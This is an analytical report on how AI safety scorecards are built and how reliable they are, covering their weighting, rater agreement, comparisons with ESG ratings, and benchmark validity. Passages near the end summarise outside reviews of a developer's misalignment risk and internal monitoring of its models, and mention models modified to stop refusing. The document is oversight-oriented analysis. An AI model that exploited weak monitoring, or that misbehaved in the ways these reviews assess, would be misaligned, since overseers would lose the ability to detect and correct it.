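Estimates can also make up a large part of a score. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) scored ten AI models on seven indicators and flagged 13 of the 70 cells as estimated, including five of the seven for xAI's Grok 4. A second table, on where the evidence came from, marks 27 cells as estimated. It lists a directly reported result for only two of the ten models on resistance to an attacker who can try 100 times. The composite scores are given to three decimal places, far more precision than such evidence supports.

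Ulurmak and Kurban themselves advise against relying on a single safety score. In their data, much of the difference between closed and open-weight models came from transparency and auditability, so it reflected what developers disclosed more than how their models behaved. The OECD describes a method called multiple imputation for missing data that nobody can obtain. The analyst fills each gap with several plausible values, and if a company's rank changes with those values, readers can see that it depends on guesses.

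### What a weight says about priorities

The AI Safety Index gives its six domains equal weight, although existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighs the indicators evenly within each domain, then

weight of one existential-safety indicator = 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24

weight of one information-sharing indicator = 1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60

The indicator for a company's strategy for keeping control of very advanced AI carries 2.5 times the weight of an indicator such as publishing system prompts or answering the institute's survey. People who worry mainly about catastrophe will probably find that ratio far too low. If existential safety made up half the total and the other domains shared the rest equally, Anthropic's average, calculated from its published letter grades, would fall from 2.55 to 2.05.

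Ravallion argues that makers of an index should make such trade-offs explicit, because users may reject them once they see them. His best example is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries by life expectancy, education and income. By his calculation, an extra year of life expectancy counted as much in the 2010 formula as about $0.50 of income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Members of the team behind the index objected that it was never a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs do not express anyone's values. Ravallion replied that they are still the relative values built into the formula. His point also applies to AI safety scores, because a company that wants a better grade will respond to the formula, whatever its makers intended.

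xAI's score fell from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 0.65 in the July 2026 edition, when it stopped answering the survey. By the same arithmetic, with even weights, going from an A to an F on the survey indicator would lower a company's score by 4.0 × 1/60, or about 0.07 points. Losing credit for the survey could therefore directly explain only about an eighth of xAI's 0.52-point fall, although reviewers may also have had less evidence on other indicators because xAI didn't respond.

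### Why equal weights do not mean equal influence

A weight shows how much the total rises when one component rises by a point, not how much that component contributes to the differences between companies. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally when scoring staff. If staff differ much more in publications (a variance of 7) than in teaching or administrative work (a variance of 1 each), and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in total scores despite having a third of the weight.

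Even if the dean rescaled the three so that their variances were equal, correlations between them could still give them unequal influence on the total. If people who do well at teaching also tend to do well at administration, with a correlation of 0.7, the two reinforce each other in the total. Teaching alone can then account for 66% of the variance in totals and publications for only 23%, although the dean promised to treat them equally.

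To measure influence, Paruolo and colleagues use

Sᵢ = V(E[y | xᵢ]) / V(y)

Here y is the total score, xᵢ is one component, V is the variance, and E[y | xᵢ] is the average total among organisations with a given value of that component. S is the share of the variance in totals that would disappear, on average, if every organisation had the same value of xᵢ. When the relationship between the component and the total is linear, S equals their squared correlation. Correlated components account for some of the same variance, so their S values can add up to more than 1.

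Another measure, the "effective weight", is the covariance between the weighted component and the total, divided by the variance of the total. Effective weights always add up to 100%, which makes them easier to compare with the official weights. Paruolo and colleagues object that they can be negative and so are not true shares of the variance, but in SaferAI's data all four are positive:

| SaferAI dimension | Official weight | Lowest and highest score | Effective weight | S, assuming straight lines |
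|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | 7% to 32% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 5% to 28% | 17% | 0.60 |
| Risk treatment | 25% | 5% to 41% | 31% | 0.79 |
| Risk governance | 25% | 7% to 49% | 31% | 0.70 |

By both measures, risk analysis and evaluation has the least influence on companies' totals. This is the dimension in which a company would state how much risk it accepts. No company does well on it, so it does little to separate them in the ranking. Similarly, existential safety has an official weight of 17% in the AI Safety Index, but its effective weight, calculated from the published letter grades, is only about 11% because six of the nine companies share an F.

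Equal weights can still be reasonable. If every airline maintained its aircraft perfectly, maintenance would not affect their ranking, but it would still matter to passengers. Under SaferAI's weights, ten more points in any dimension add 2.5 points to the total. The weights would mislead only a reader who took them to mean that each dimension explains a quarter of the differences between companies.

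Changing the weights often cannot give each indicator the influence that an index's makers intended. The 2009 Human Development Index had official weights ranging from 11% to 33%, but Paruolo and colleagues found that its four indicators had almost equal influence, with S between 0.78 and 0.84. Countries that did well on one indicator tended to do well on all four, so the weights were "little more than cosmetic". When they looked for weights that would produce the intended influence in five indices, they found that no set of positive weights could do so for four of them.

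Weights make more difference when companies have different strengths, as the two leaders in SaferAI's table do. OpenAI is ahead on identification and analysis, while Anthropic is ahead on treatment and governance. Let g be the weight of governance, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. Anthropic averages 29.3 on those three and OpenAI 32.7, so the two companies tie when

29.3(1 − g) + 49g = 32.7(1 − g) + 35g

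OpenAI comes first if governance counts for less than about 19% of the score instead of 25%. If all sets of four positive weights are equally likely, Anthropic leads in about 57% of them.

### What an average lets a company offset

A geometric mean reduces compensation by multiplying the components instead of adding them. With four dimensions, it is the fourth root of their product:

Anthropic: (26 × 21 × 41 × 49)^(1/4) ≈ 32.4

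OpenAI: (32 × 28 × 38 × 35)^(1/4) ≈ 33.0

OpenAI scores higher because its four scores are more even, but rounding in the published scores could explain the small gap. Under the stricter rule of taking the lowest of the four scores, OpenAI leads clearly, 28 to 21.

A geometric mean gives a company more reason to improve its weakest area than an ordinary average does. xAI scores 5% for risk treatment and 22% for risk identification. One more percentage point in either would raise its ordinary average by 0.25 points. Its geometric mean would rise by about 0.65 points if the gain were in treatment, but by about 0.15 if it were in identification.

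That can go too far, as Ravallion found after the Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010. Zimbabwe's income was so low that improvements in anything else barely raised its score. It would have needed a life expectancy of more than 150 years to catch up with the country ranked just above it. Whether AI safety scores should work this way depends on the practices being combined. Multiplying makes sense for capability tests and the authority to delay a release, since the tests do little good without that authority. But a good whistleblowing policy is still useful at a company that does not watermark its images.

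If the AI Safety Index gave each company its lowest grade instead of its average, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+ and Google DeepMind would get a D. The other six companies would fail, because each has an F for existential safety. Only three fail under the average. The lowest-grade rule would expose the industry's worst weakness, but it would also give Meta and Mistral the same grade, although Meta has a C- for its safety framework and Mistral has an F.

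Anthropic's last two results show how much an average can conceal:

| Edition | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.67 | B | C+ | C+ | D | B- | A- |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |

All six grades changed, but the total moved by 0.01. Over the same period, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework went up, even though one reviewer thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

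These facts are compatible because reviewers also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies', and they may have let its definitions and thresholds make up for the weaker promise. If so, this happened within a single domain grade, where no rule for combining domains could undo it. Even the lowest-grade rule would have shown an improvement, from D to D+. Only a separate mark for the promise to pause would have shown the retreat. The comparison between editions is also imperfect because both the panel and the indicators had changed.

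### Where one letter ends and the next begins

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 over a few hundredths of a point. Its score of 2.28 was 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+, and its December score was apparently 2.31, just above it. Even if all seven reviewers graded OpenAI in every domain, raising about three of their 42 grades by one step would have kept it at C+. Both companies' scores barely changed, but readers who saw only the letters would think that OpenAI got worse while Anthropic, still at C+, stayed the same.

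The institute also appears to round grades down, which matters more than that. Rounding to the nearest letter instead would raise six of the nine grades without any reviewer changing their opinion. Anthropic would get a B- and OpenAI a C+, while xAI and DeepSeek would move from F to D-, leaving Mistral as the only company to fail.

### How much of the ranking survives

Defenders of composite scores can answer that these choices mostly affect close contests. The OECD advises makers of an index to vary their choices and see how much the results move. Here are the ranks of SaferAI's twelve companies under four of the methods above:

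| Company | Average | Geometric mean | Average after rescaling from 0 to 1 | Lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9= |
| Amazon | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6= |
| xAI | 8 | 9 | 6 | 11= |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6= |
| Magic | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
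| Naver | 11 | 11 | 11 | 9= |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11= |

Anthropic and OpenAI are always the top two, though their order changes, and the next three companies always keep the same ranks. The middle of the table is much less stable, with xAI ranging from sixth to joint last because its framework has so little on risk treatment.

Anthropic and OpenAI also stay ahead of the other companies under nearly all weightings. Anthropic scores higher than third-placed G42 in all four dimensions, so no set of positive weights could put G42 ahead of it. G42 overtakes OpenAI in fewer than 1% of possible weightings, and Meta overtakes Anthropic in about 2%. SaferAI's marks therefore give good support to the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI have the most complete frameworks, but not to the claim that Anthropic's is better than OpenAI's.

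In the AI Safety Index, even first place depends little on the weights. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, and OpenAI is only slightly ahead in the sixth, risk assessment. OpenAI's letter grades are at least as high as Google DeepMind's in every domain, and DeepMind's are at least as high as Meta's. If all 37 indicators were weighted equally, instead of the six domains, every company's average, calculated from the published letter grades, would rise, but the order of all nine would stay the same.

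A general assurance that an index is robust is less useful than checks on particular companies' ranks. Makers often report that two versions of their index correlate strongly. Ravallion describes such a check on the World Bank's ranking of how easy countries make it to do business, in which two versions had a correlation of 0.98, yet one country fell from about 50th place to 80th. Such a drop matters to the government concerned, and a similar one could lose an AI developer a contract, however strong the correlation.

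These tests also vary only how scores are calculated from the marks. All four columns of the table use the same criteria and the same 780 marks, so an error in either would affect every column. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, comes third in all four, but changing the formula can't show whether that help affected its marks.

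## Do different assessors reach the same result?

Different assessors might give the same organisation different marks. Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues (1996) reported in *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* that by the mid-1990s the US Navy and Air Force were using assessment scores to help decide which software companies won contracts. They argued that the software industry needed more confidence that results reflected the organisations and not "the idiosyncrasies of those doing the assessments".

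Researchers tested whether different assessors reach the same result by having two groups rate the same work independently. The makers of the AI scorecards have not published a comparable test, though some of their figures can be used for a rough one.

### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of ratings on which two assessors agree makes them look more consistent than they are, because they will sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two assessors each mark 90% of practices as "in place" at random, without looking at any evidence. Both will say yes 81% of the time and both will say no 1% of the time, so they will agree 82% of the time.

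Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of ratings on which the assessors agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each assessor uses each rating. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

El Emam and Goldenson work through an invented example on the four-point scale of ISO/IEC 15504, the continuous standard for software processes. Their proportions correspond to 39 ratings:

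| | Group 2: Fully achieved | Largely | Partially | Not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1: Fully achieved** | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| **Largely** | 0 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 15 |
| **Partially** | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| **Not achieved** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | 2 | 11 | 18 | 8 | 39 |

The groups agree on the 15 ratings along the diagonal, which El Emam and Goldenson round to 0.384 of the total. Group 1 uses "partially" for 31% of its ratings and Group 2 for 46%, so by chance both would use it for about 14%. Adding the chance agreement for all four possible ratings gives 0.273. Kappa is therefore (0.384 − 0.273) / (1 − 0.273), or 0.153, which is very poor agreement.

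A single kappa value doesn't show how the groups disagreed. Group 1 gave the higher rating in 23 of the 24 disagreements, so the groups differ mainly in how strict they are. In 20 of the disagreements, the ratings were only one step apart. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and if the penalty grows evenly with each step, the result here rises to about 0.33. But El Emam and Goldenson say that nobody had found a weighting with a real meaning for software assessments.

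A difference in strictness between Group 1 and Group 2 matters if they assess different bidders. Some buyers preferred to send one team to every contractor because a team's strictness largely cancels out when it assesses all the bidders. Even then, a different team might have chosen another winner.

### How well software assessors agreed

El Emam and Goldenson summarise the kappa values for agreement between assessors in trials of ISO/IEC 15504. A quarter of the assessed processes had a kappa of 0.44 or less, half had 0.62 or less, and a quarter had more than 0.78. On a benchmark used for doctors' diagnoses, values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent, so agreement was better than poor for at least three quarters of the processes. These results don't cover the CMM, whose assessors used a different method.

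The trials also made agreement easier than it would be in practice. Both groups attended the same interviews and read the same documents, then gave their ratings separately. Two teams that visited at different times would interview different people and ask different questions, so their results would probably agree less. The researchers had good reasons not to test this, since repeating every interview would have been expensive and staff might have learned the "right" answers from the first team.

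Different teams reportedly reached inconsistent results about the same organisation. Defenders replied that the teams had often looked at different parts of it, or at least interviewed different people. That may excuse the assessors, but a contractor's level is still unreliable if it depends on which staff the team happens to meet.

In 1996, 26 people at a meeting of experienced assessors rated how much different factors influence the reliability of assessments. The lead assessor's experience ranked highest, with 92% saying it had a high influence, and 85% said the same about clear process definitions. A later study found that inexperienced assessors can give quite different results from experienced ones.

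Only 3 of the 26 thought it mattered much whether assessors came from inside or outside the organisation. Yet earlier research had found signs that this systematically biases results. Insiders may favour their own organisation, or may know things that outsiders don't. Outsiders who don't understand the business may underrate how well it carries out a practice. This matters for AI maturity models that let either a company or an outsider fill in the questionnaire, because the two might use the scale differently.

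### A reliability of 0.9

El Emam and Goldenson also quote a rule of thumb that a measure needs a reliability of at least 0.9 when people use it for important decisions. For basic research 0.8 is enough, and for early work on a new instrument 0.7. The rule refers to Cronbach's alpha, not kappa. Alpha measures internal consistency, or how far the answers to different questions rise and fall together:

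α = N/(N − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

N is the number of items. In another of El Emam and Goldenson's examples, the variances of five items add up to 15.81, and the variance of their total score is 53.95. Alpha is 1.25 × (1 − 0.293), or 0.88, just short of the standard for important decisions.

An early questionnaire for software maturity had high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 to 0.94 for 85 questions. El Emam and Goldenson estimate that alpha would have been only 0.78 to 0.84 with 26 similar questions, because it rises with the number of items. Alpha measures how consistent the answers are with one another, not whether a second assessor would agree with them. If one assessor likes an organisation and marks it generously on everything, the answers will be very consistent, but another assessor may still disagree with all of them.

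The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies in six domains. If each domain counts as an item, the letter grades published in July 2026 give an alpha of about 0.97, which means that companies that do well in one domain tend to do well in the others. This could be because some companies are more careful in general, or because reviewers' overall opinions of a company affected all their grades for it. Telling these explanations apart would require each reviewer's grades.

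### Disagreement inside the AI scorecards

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Its December 2025 and July 2026 reports include average grades but no measure of how far the reviewers differed. However, the institute published the December domain scores to two decimal places, which is enough to show that some reviewers disagreed.

xAI scored 0.57 for current harms. The lowest passing grade, a D-, is worth 0.7 points, so at least one reviewer must have given an F. No mixture of F's and D-'s from a panel of up to eight people averages 0.57, so someone else must have given a D or better. The same reasoning applies to the 0.55 that DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each got for their safety frameworks. Neither company had published a framework. The reviewers had the same evidence but differed by at least two grade steps on how to mark a document that didn't exist.

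All eight scores for current harms also match averages of three grades, the fewest that the December edition allowed. With so few reviewers, one person's opinion can change a company's rank. If one of three reviewers had given Meta a grade one full letter higher, its current-harms score would have risen by 0.33 and its overall score by about 0.06, from 1.10 to 1.16, putting it ahead of Z.ai at 1.12.

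Repeating an assessment is another way to check reliability, and the index comes out twice a year. For the eight companies in both the December and July editions, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.79. The top three kept their places, but the correlation among the other five is only 0.10. El Emam and Goldenson explain that such comparisons are hard to interpret, because a low correlation may mean that the organisations have changed, and a high one may mean that assessors remember and repeat their earlier ratings. Both are plausible here, since companies changed their policies between editions and six of the seven July reviewers had also served in December.

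Four of those seven had also served on the panel for the first edition, in 2024. The Future of Life Institute said then that it had looked for reviewers mainly in universities, to reduce conflicts of interest. A stable panel of academics helps keep the standard consistent, but even if its members agreed perfectly, a different panel, such as one of safety engineers from other industries, might still give different grades.

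SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks don't show how closely independent assessors would agree. One researcher scored each part and two others reviewed the scores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage meets a criterion, and say that they kept revising until disagreements were minimal. This probably improved the scores, because a reviewer can catch a passage that the first researcher missed. But agreement reached through discussion doesn't show how far apart the assessors started, and a reviewer who has already seen the first score is likely to be influenced by it.

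The software trials also ended with a discussion and an agreed rating, but each group recorded its own ratings first, and the researchers calculated kappa from those. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, which proposes A to F grades on seven criteria, suggests methods that could produce the same kind of record, including a survey of graders and a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. Their first answers show how much they disagreed before they influenced one another.

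Changing the score on a single criterion could erase a narrow lead in SaferAI's ratings. Meta's four dimension scores average 21.25% and Google DeepMind's average 20.5%. There are 65 criteria, so one of average weight counts for about 1.5% of the total. Raising DeepMind's score on such a criterion from 25% to 75% would add about 0.77 percentage points, slightly more than Meta's 0.75-point lead.

### Where the scorecards disagree

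Goldenson and colleagues use the term "concurrent validity" for the degree to which different assessment methods give equivalent scores. Five companies appeared both in SaferAI's ratings and in the AI Safety Index in late 2025:

| Company | SaferAI | Rank | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 2.67 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.31 | 2 | 0 |
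| Meta | 21% | 3 | 1.10 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 2.08 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 1.17 | 4 | 1 |

The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.70

A random ordering of five companies would agree at least this well about 12% of the time, so this fairly good agreement could be due to chance. It also depends entirely on the top two companies. For the other three, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, the correlation is −0.5. Three companies are too few for that number to mean much, but it provides no evidence of agreement below the top two.

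Comparing SaferAI's late-2025 ranking with the institute's July 2026 ranking gives a correlation of 0.90, because Meta had overtaken xAI. This comparison is less natural, since both the companies and their frameworks had changed by then. Even a correlation of 1 would not mean that two assessors agreed about how good the companies were. El Emam and Goldenson distinguish association, where one set of ratings predicts the other, from agreement, where the ratings are the same. If one assessor grades every company exactly one grade lower than another does, their rankings will be identical even though none of their grades match.

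The assessors disagree most clearly about how Google DeepMind compares with Meta. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, while the institute gave DeepMind almost twice Meta's score. AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind four times Meta's score.

The institute also scored DeepMind well above Meta on safety frameworks alone, by 2.45 to 1.62, even though it takes its indicators for that domain from SaferAI. Both assessments found Meta's risk modelling clearer, and Stelling and colleagues also marked DeepMind down for loose phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". But the institute's reviewers criticised Meta for covering a narrow range of risks and not defining how it would halt development, and they praised DeepMind for adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers.

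In July 2026, after SaferAI had also given the institute its underlying evidence, DeepMind still led in this domain, but only by a C to a C-.

### The same problem in ESG ratings

Agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices show similar disagreement. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six major agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, so a company that one agency rated highly could easily get a mediocre rating from another.

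They then matched the agencies' indicators to a common list of categories, which allowed them to divide the disagreement into parts:

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same category differently, for example judging labour practices by staff turnover or by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies include different categories, for example counting or ignoring lobbying | 38% |
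| Weights | Agencies attach different importance to the same categories | 6% |

Most of the disagreement was about how well a company did in a category that both agencies had included. The weights, which critics of composite scores often focus on, explained very little. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", meaning that an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to rate it well in individual categories too. A similar effect could help explain why scores across the AI Safety Index's six domains are so consistent.

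The assessors' scores for the five AI companies have an ordinary correlation of about 0.83, higher than for any pair of ESG agencies. This is weak evidence that AI assessors agree more than ESG agencies do. Berg and colleagues compared hundreds of companies, but with only five, agreement on two leaders can produce a high correlation. The AI assessments also share some indicators.

There are too few companies to divide up the disagreement between AI scorecards in the same way, but all three sources are probably present. The scorecards differ greatly in scope, since SaferAI reads only frameworks and the AI Safety Index covers much more.

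The safety framework results suggest that measurement matters too. The institute placed DeepMind about four-fifths of the way from Meta's score to Anthropic's 2.65. Changing the weights of SaferAI's four dimensions could not produce this result. DeepMind scores higher than Meta only in risk treatment, by 27% to 20%, and Anthropic has 41% there. Even if only risk treatment counted, DeepMind would be a third of the way from Meta to Anthropic, and giving any weight to the other dimensions would make the fit worse. The institute's reviewers must have judged some parts of the frameworks differently from SaferAI, or weighted details within the dimensions very differently.

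### What the word "safety" can cover

Stelling and colleagues reply that the scorecards "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different aspects of safety practice. This is a good answer for the overall scores. Meta could have written more explicit commitments than DeepMind but done less research on extreme risks, in which case SaferAI and AI Lab Watch would both be right.

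If the scorecards measure different things, none of them can support the claim that one company is "safer" than another. Each supports only a claim about what it measured, such as written commitments for SaferAI. Anthropic and OpenAI do well on all three scorecards, so the choice of scorecard makes little difference to the claim that they lead the other large developers. But whether Meta or DeepMind ranks higher depends on which scorecard is used.

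The reply also doesn't explain why SaferAI and the institute's reviewers disagreed about safety frameworks, since both were judging what companies had published about managing severe risks, under the same four headings. Either some of the assessors misjudged the documents, or they have different ideas of what makes a framework good. If their ideas differ, more careful reading won't make their scores agree, because some will still prefer a precise promise about a few risks and others a looser promise about many.

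## Do AI safety scores track what companies do, or how much harm follows?

Even if all assessors agreed about a company's safety framework, their scores would rate only a document. Some evidence exists on whether companies do what their documents say, and on whether the tests used in safety scores measure risk. The closest precedent for judging whether a score can predict harm is an index of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic.

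### Promises and published conduct

In their ratings for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assess only written commitments. They conclude that current frameworks help a company plan more than they help outsiders hold it to account. Some companies have also revised their frameworks without explaining why, so outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' promises with their conduct. Sixteen companies had signed eight voluntary commitments that the White House drew up in 2023. These included having people inside and outside the company attack its models to find flaws, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

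The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company got 1 on an indicator if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 of doing what the indicator describes, and 0 if the researchers found none. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, or four. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks.

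Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. This commitment had three indicators, so the sixteen companies could have earned 48 points in total. They earned about eight, and eleven of the companies earned none.

That result may be weak evidence about security itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company describing its defences in detail could help a thief, and that some signatories largely don't develop their own models. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly because they thought it fairer if "companies themselves control their scores". Their study therefore compares what companies promised with what they later published about themselves. It can't show whether a company would have done the same things without signing.

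The results do agree with SaferAI's in one respect. Eight companies appear in both studies. The six that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places in the White House study and also score higher than NVIDIA and Cohere in SaferAI's ratings. If the two rankings were unrelated, the same two companies would take the bottom two places in both only one time in 28. So companies with fuller frameworks also tend to publish more evidence of acting on their promises, though this could just mean that some companies publish more of everything.

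The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also uses journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, so it has a better chance of catching a company that breaks its promises. Without such accounts, the institute has to trust official reports and has difficulty telling a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

A company can also be wrong about its own practices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its use of classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests or answers. The gap affected protection against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the company had not noticed it earlier. An assessor who read that Anthropic had this safeguard would have marked it as present, and Anthropic's own staff might have done the same. The disclosure came a month after the July edition of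 the AI Safety Index, so the reviewers could not take it into account.

### What an evaluator learns from inside

An evaluator who sees a company's private evidence can check how misleading the public record is. METR has done this at Anthropic, which publishes reports on the risk of its models causing a catastrophe.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR staff (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report was far from adequate to confidently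 rule out misalignment.

The withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring of models inside the company is one of the AI Safety Index's four indicators of existential safety. The index's reviewers didn't have those examples, so they may have graded Anthropic too generously on that indicator.

The three reviewers had modest access. They relied on one internal document and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but the company removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

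METR had much more access for a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speed-up could leave a company less time to notice and fix safety problems. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

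*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

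According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. METR's review is better than the company's word alone, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, and scorecard makers can't grade evidence they haven't seen.

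Outside review can also expose weak arguments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In both reviews of the August report, METR agreed with the verdict of "low" risk, but the private evidence made some details look worse than the public evidence did. Both reviews concern Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index. If the public record makes every company look better than it is by about the same amount, the grades are too high but the ranking is still right. If companies that refuse access have more to hide, the ranking understates how far ahead the open companies are. But a company could also have good practices and simply not want outside reviewers, and we can't tell from the reviews of Anthropic which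 of these is usual.

### Do safety benchmarks measure risk?

The AI Safety Index's "current harms" domain is meant to cover outcomes, and four of its nine indicators are sets of safety benchmarks. Two are from Stanford University, one is TrustLLM, and one is from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests and stays honest under pressure.

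The main parts of a benchmark of this kind are a set of prompts, such as requests for help with fraud, and a scorer, which decides whether each answer is unsafe. The scorer is usually another AI model with written instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much each part affects the result. They paired every set of prompts with every scorer from five popular benchmarks that all base their categories of harm on AI companies' usage policies, making 25 combinations. They ran these on 13 openly available models: four ordinary assistants, six versions that other people had trained further (often for a field such as finance or medicine), and three versions modified to stop them refusing requests.

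Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers then judged the same answers. For the prompts from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions, they reached very different results:

| Scorer taken from | Share of the same answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

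The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's counts only answers that contain specific harmful details. Both standards are defensible, but a figure such as "12% unsafe" means little unless the reader knows which one the testers used.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the scorer affected the unsafe rate of 8 of the 13 models more than changing the prompts did. The typical standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. The difference was clearest for the modified and specialised models and smaller for ordinary assistants. The researchers call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

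A strict scorer doesn't necessarily change a ranking, because it may be equally strict with every model. Under every combination of prompts and scorer, Google's Gemma-2 was among the three safest models, and two of the three models modified to stop refusing were among the four least safe. But one finance model in the middle of the ranking moved by nine places depending on the combination.

The researchers then used a test from psychology to see whether the benchmarks measure the harms they name. If two benchmarks both measure how a model handles privacy, they should rank models on privacy in much the same order. They should certainly agree with each other more than one benchmark's privacy ranking agrees with its own ranking on fraud. The table gives the average rank correlations:

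| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
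| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The first four categories pass, but by no more than 0.03, which could easily be chance with 13 models. The close agreement between benchmarks on the first six categories is more informative. Benchmarks also rank models in much the same order whichever of these six harms they test, perhaps because some models refuse more than others. The last three categories fail badly. For instance, scorers disagreed about whether a general explanation of how surveillance cameras can expose private information was harmful. A model's privacy result therefore depends heavily on which benchmark the tester chose.

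The Future of Life Institute doesn't name any of these five benchmarks or grade these 13 models, so the results apply to its grades only by analogy. If the analogy holds, large differences between companies' benchmark results deserve more trust than small ones, and results on fraud deserve more trust than results on privacy. Benchmark results also have a limited effect on the overall grade. If reviewers weigh the nine indicators evenly, the four benchmark indicators make up 4/54, or about 7%, of the total. Going from an A to an F on all four would lower a company's overall score by 0.30 points, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

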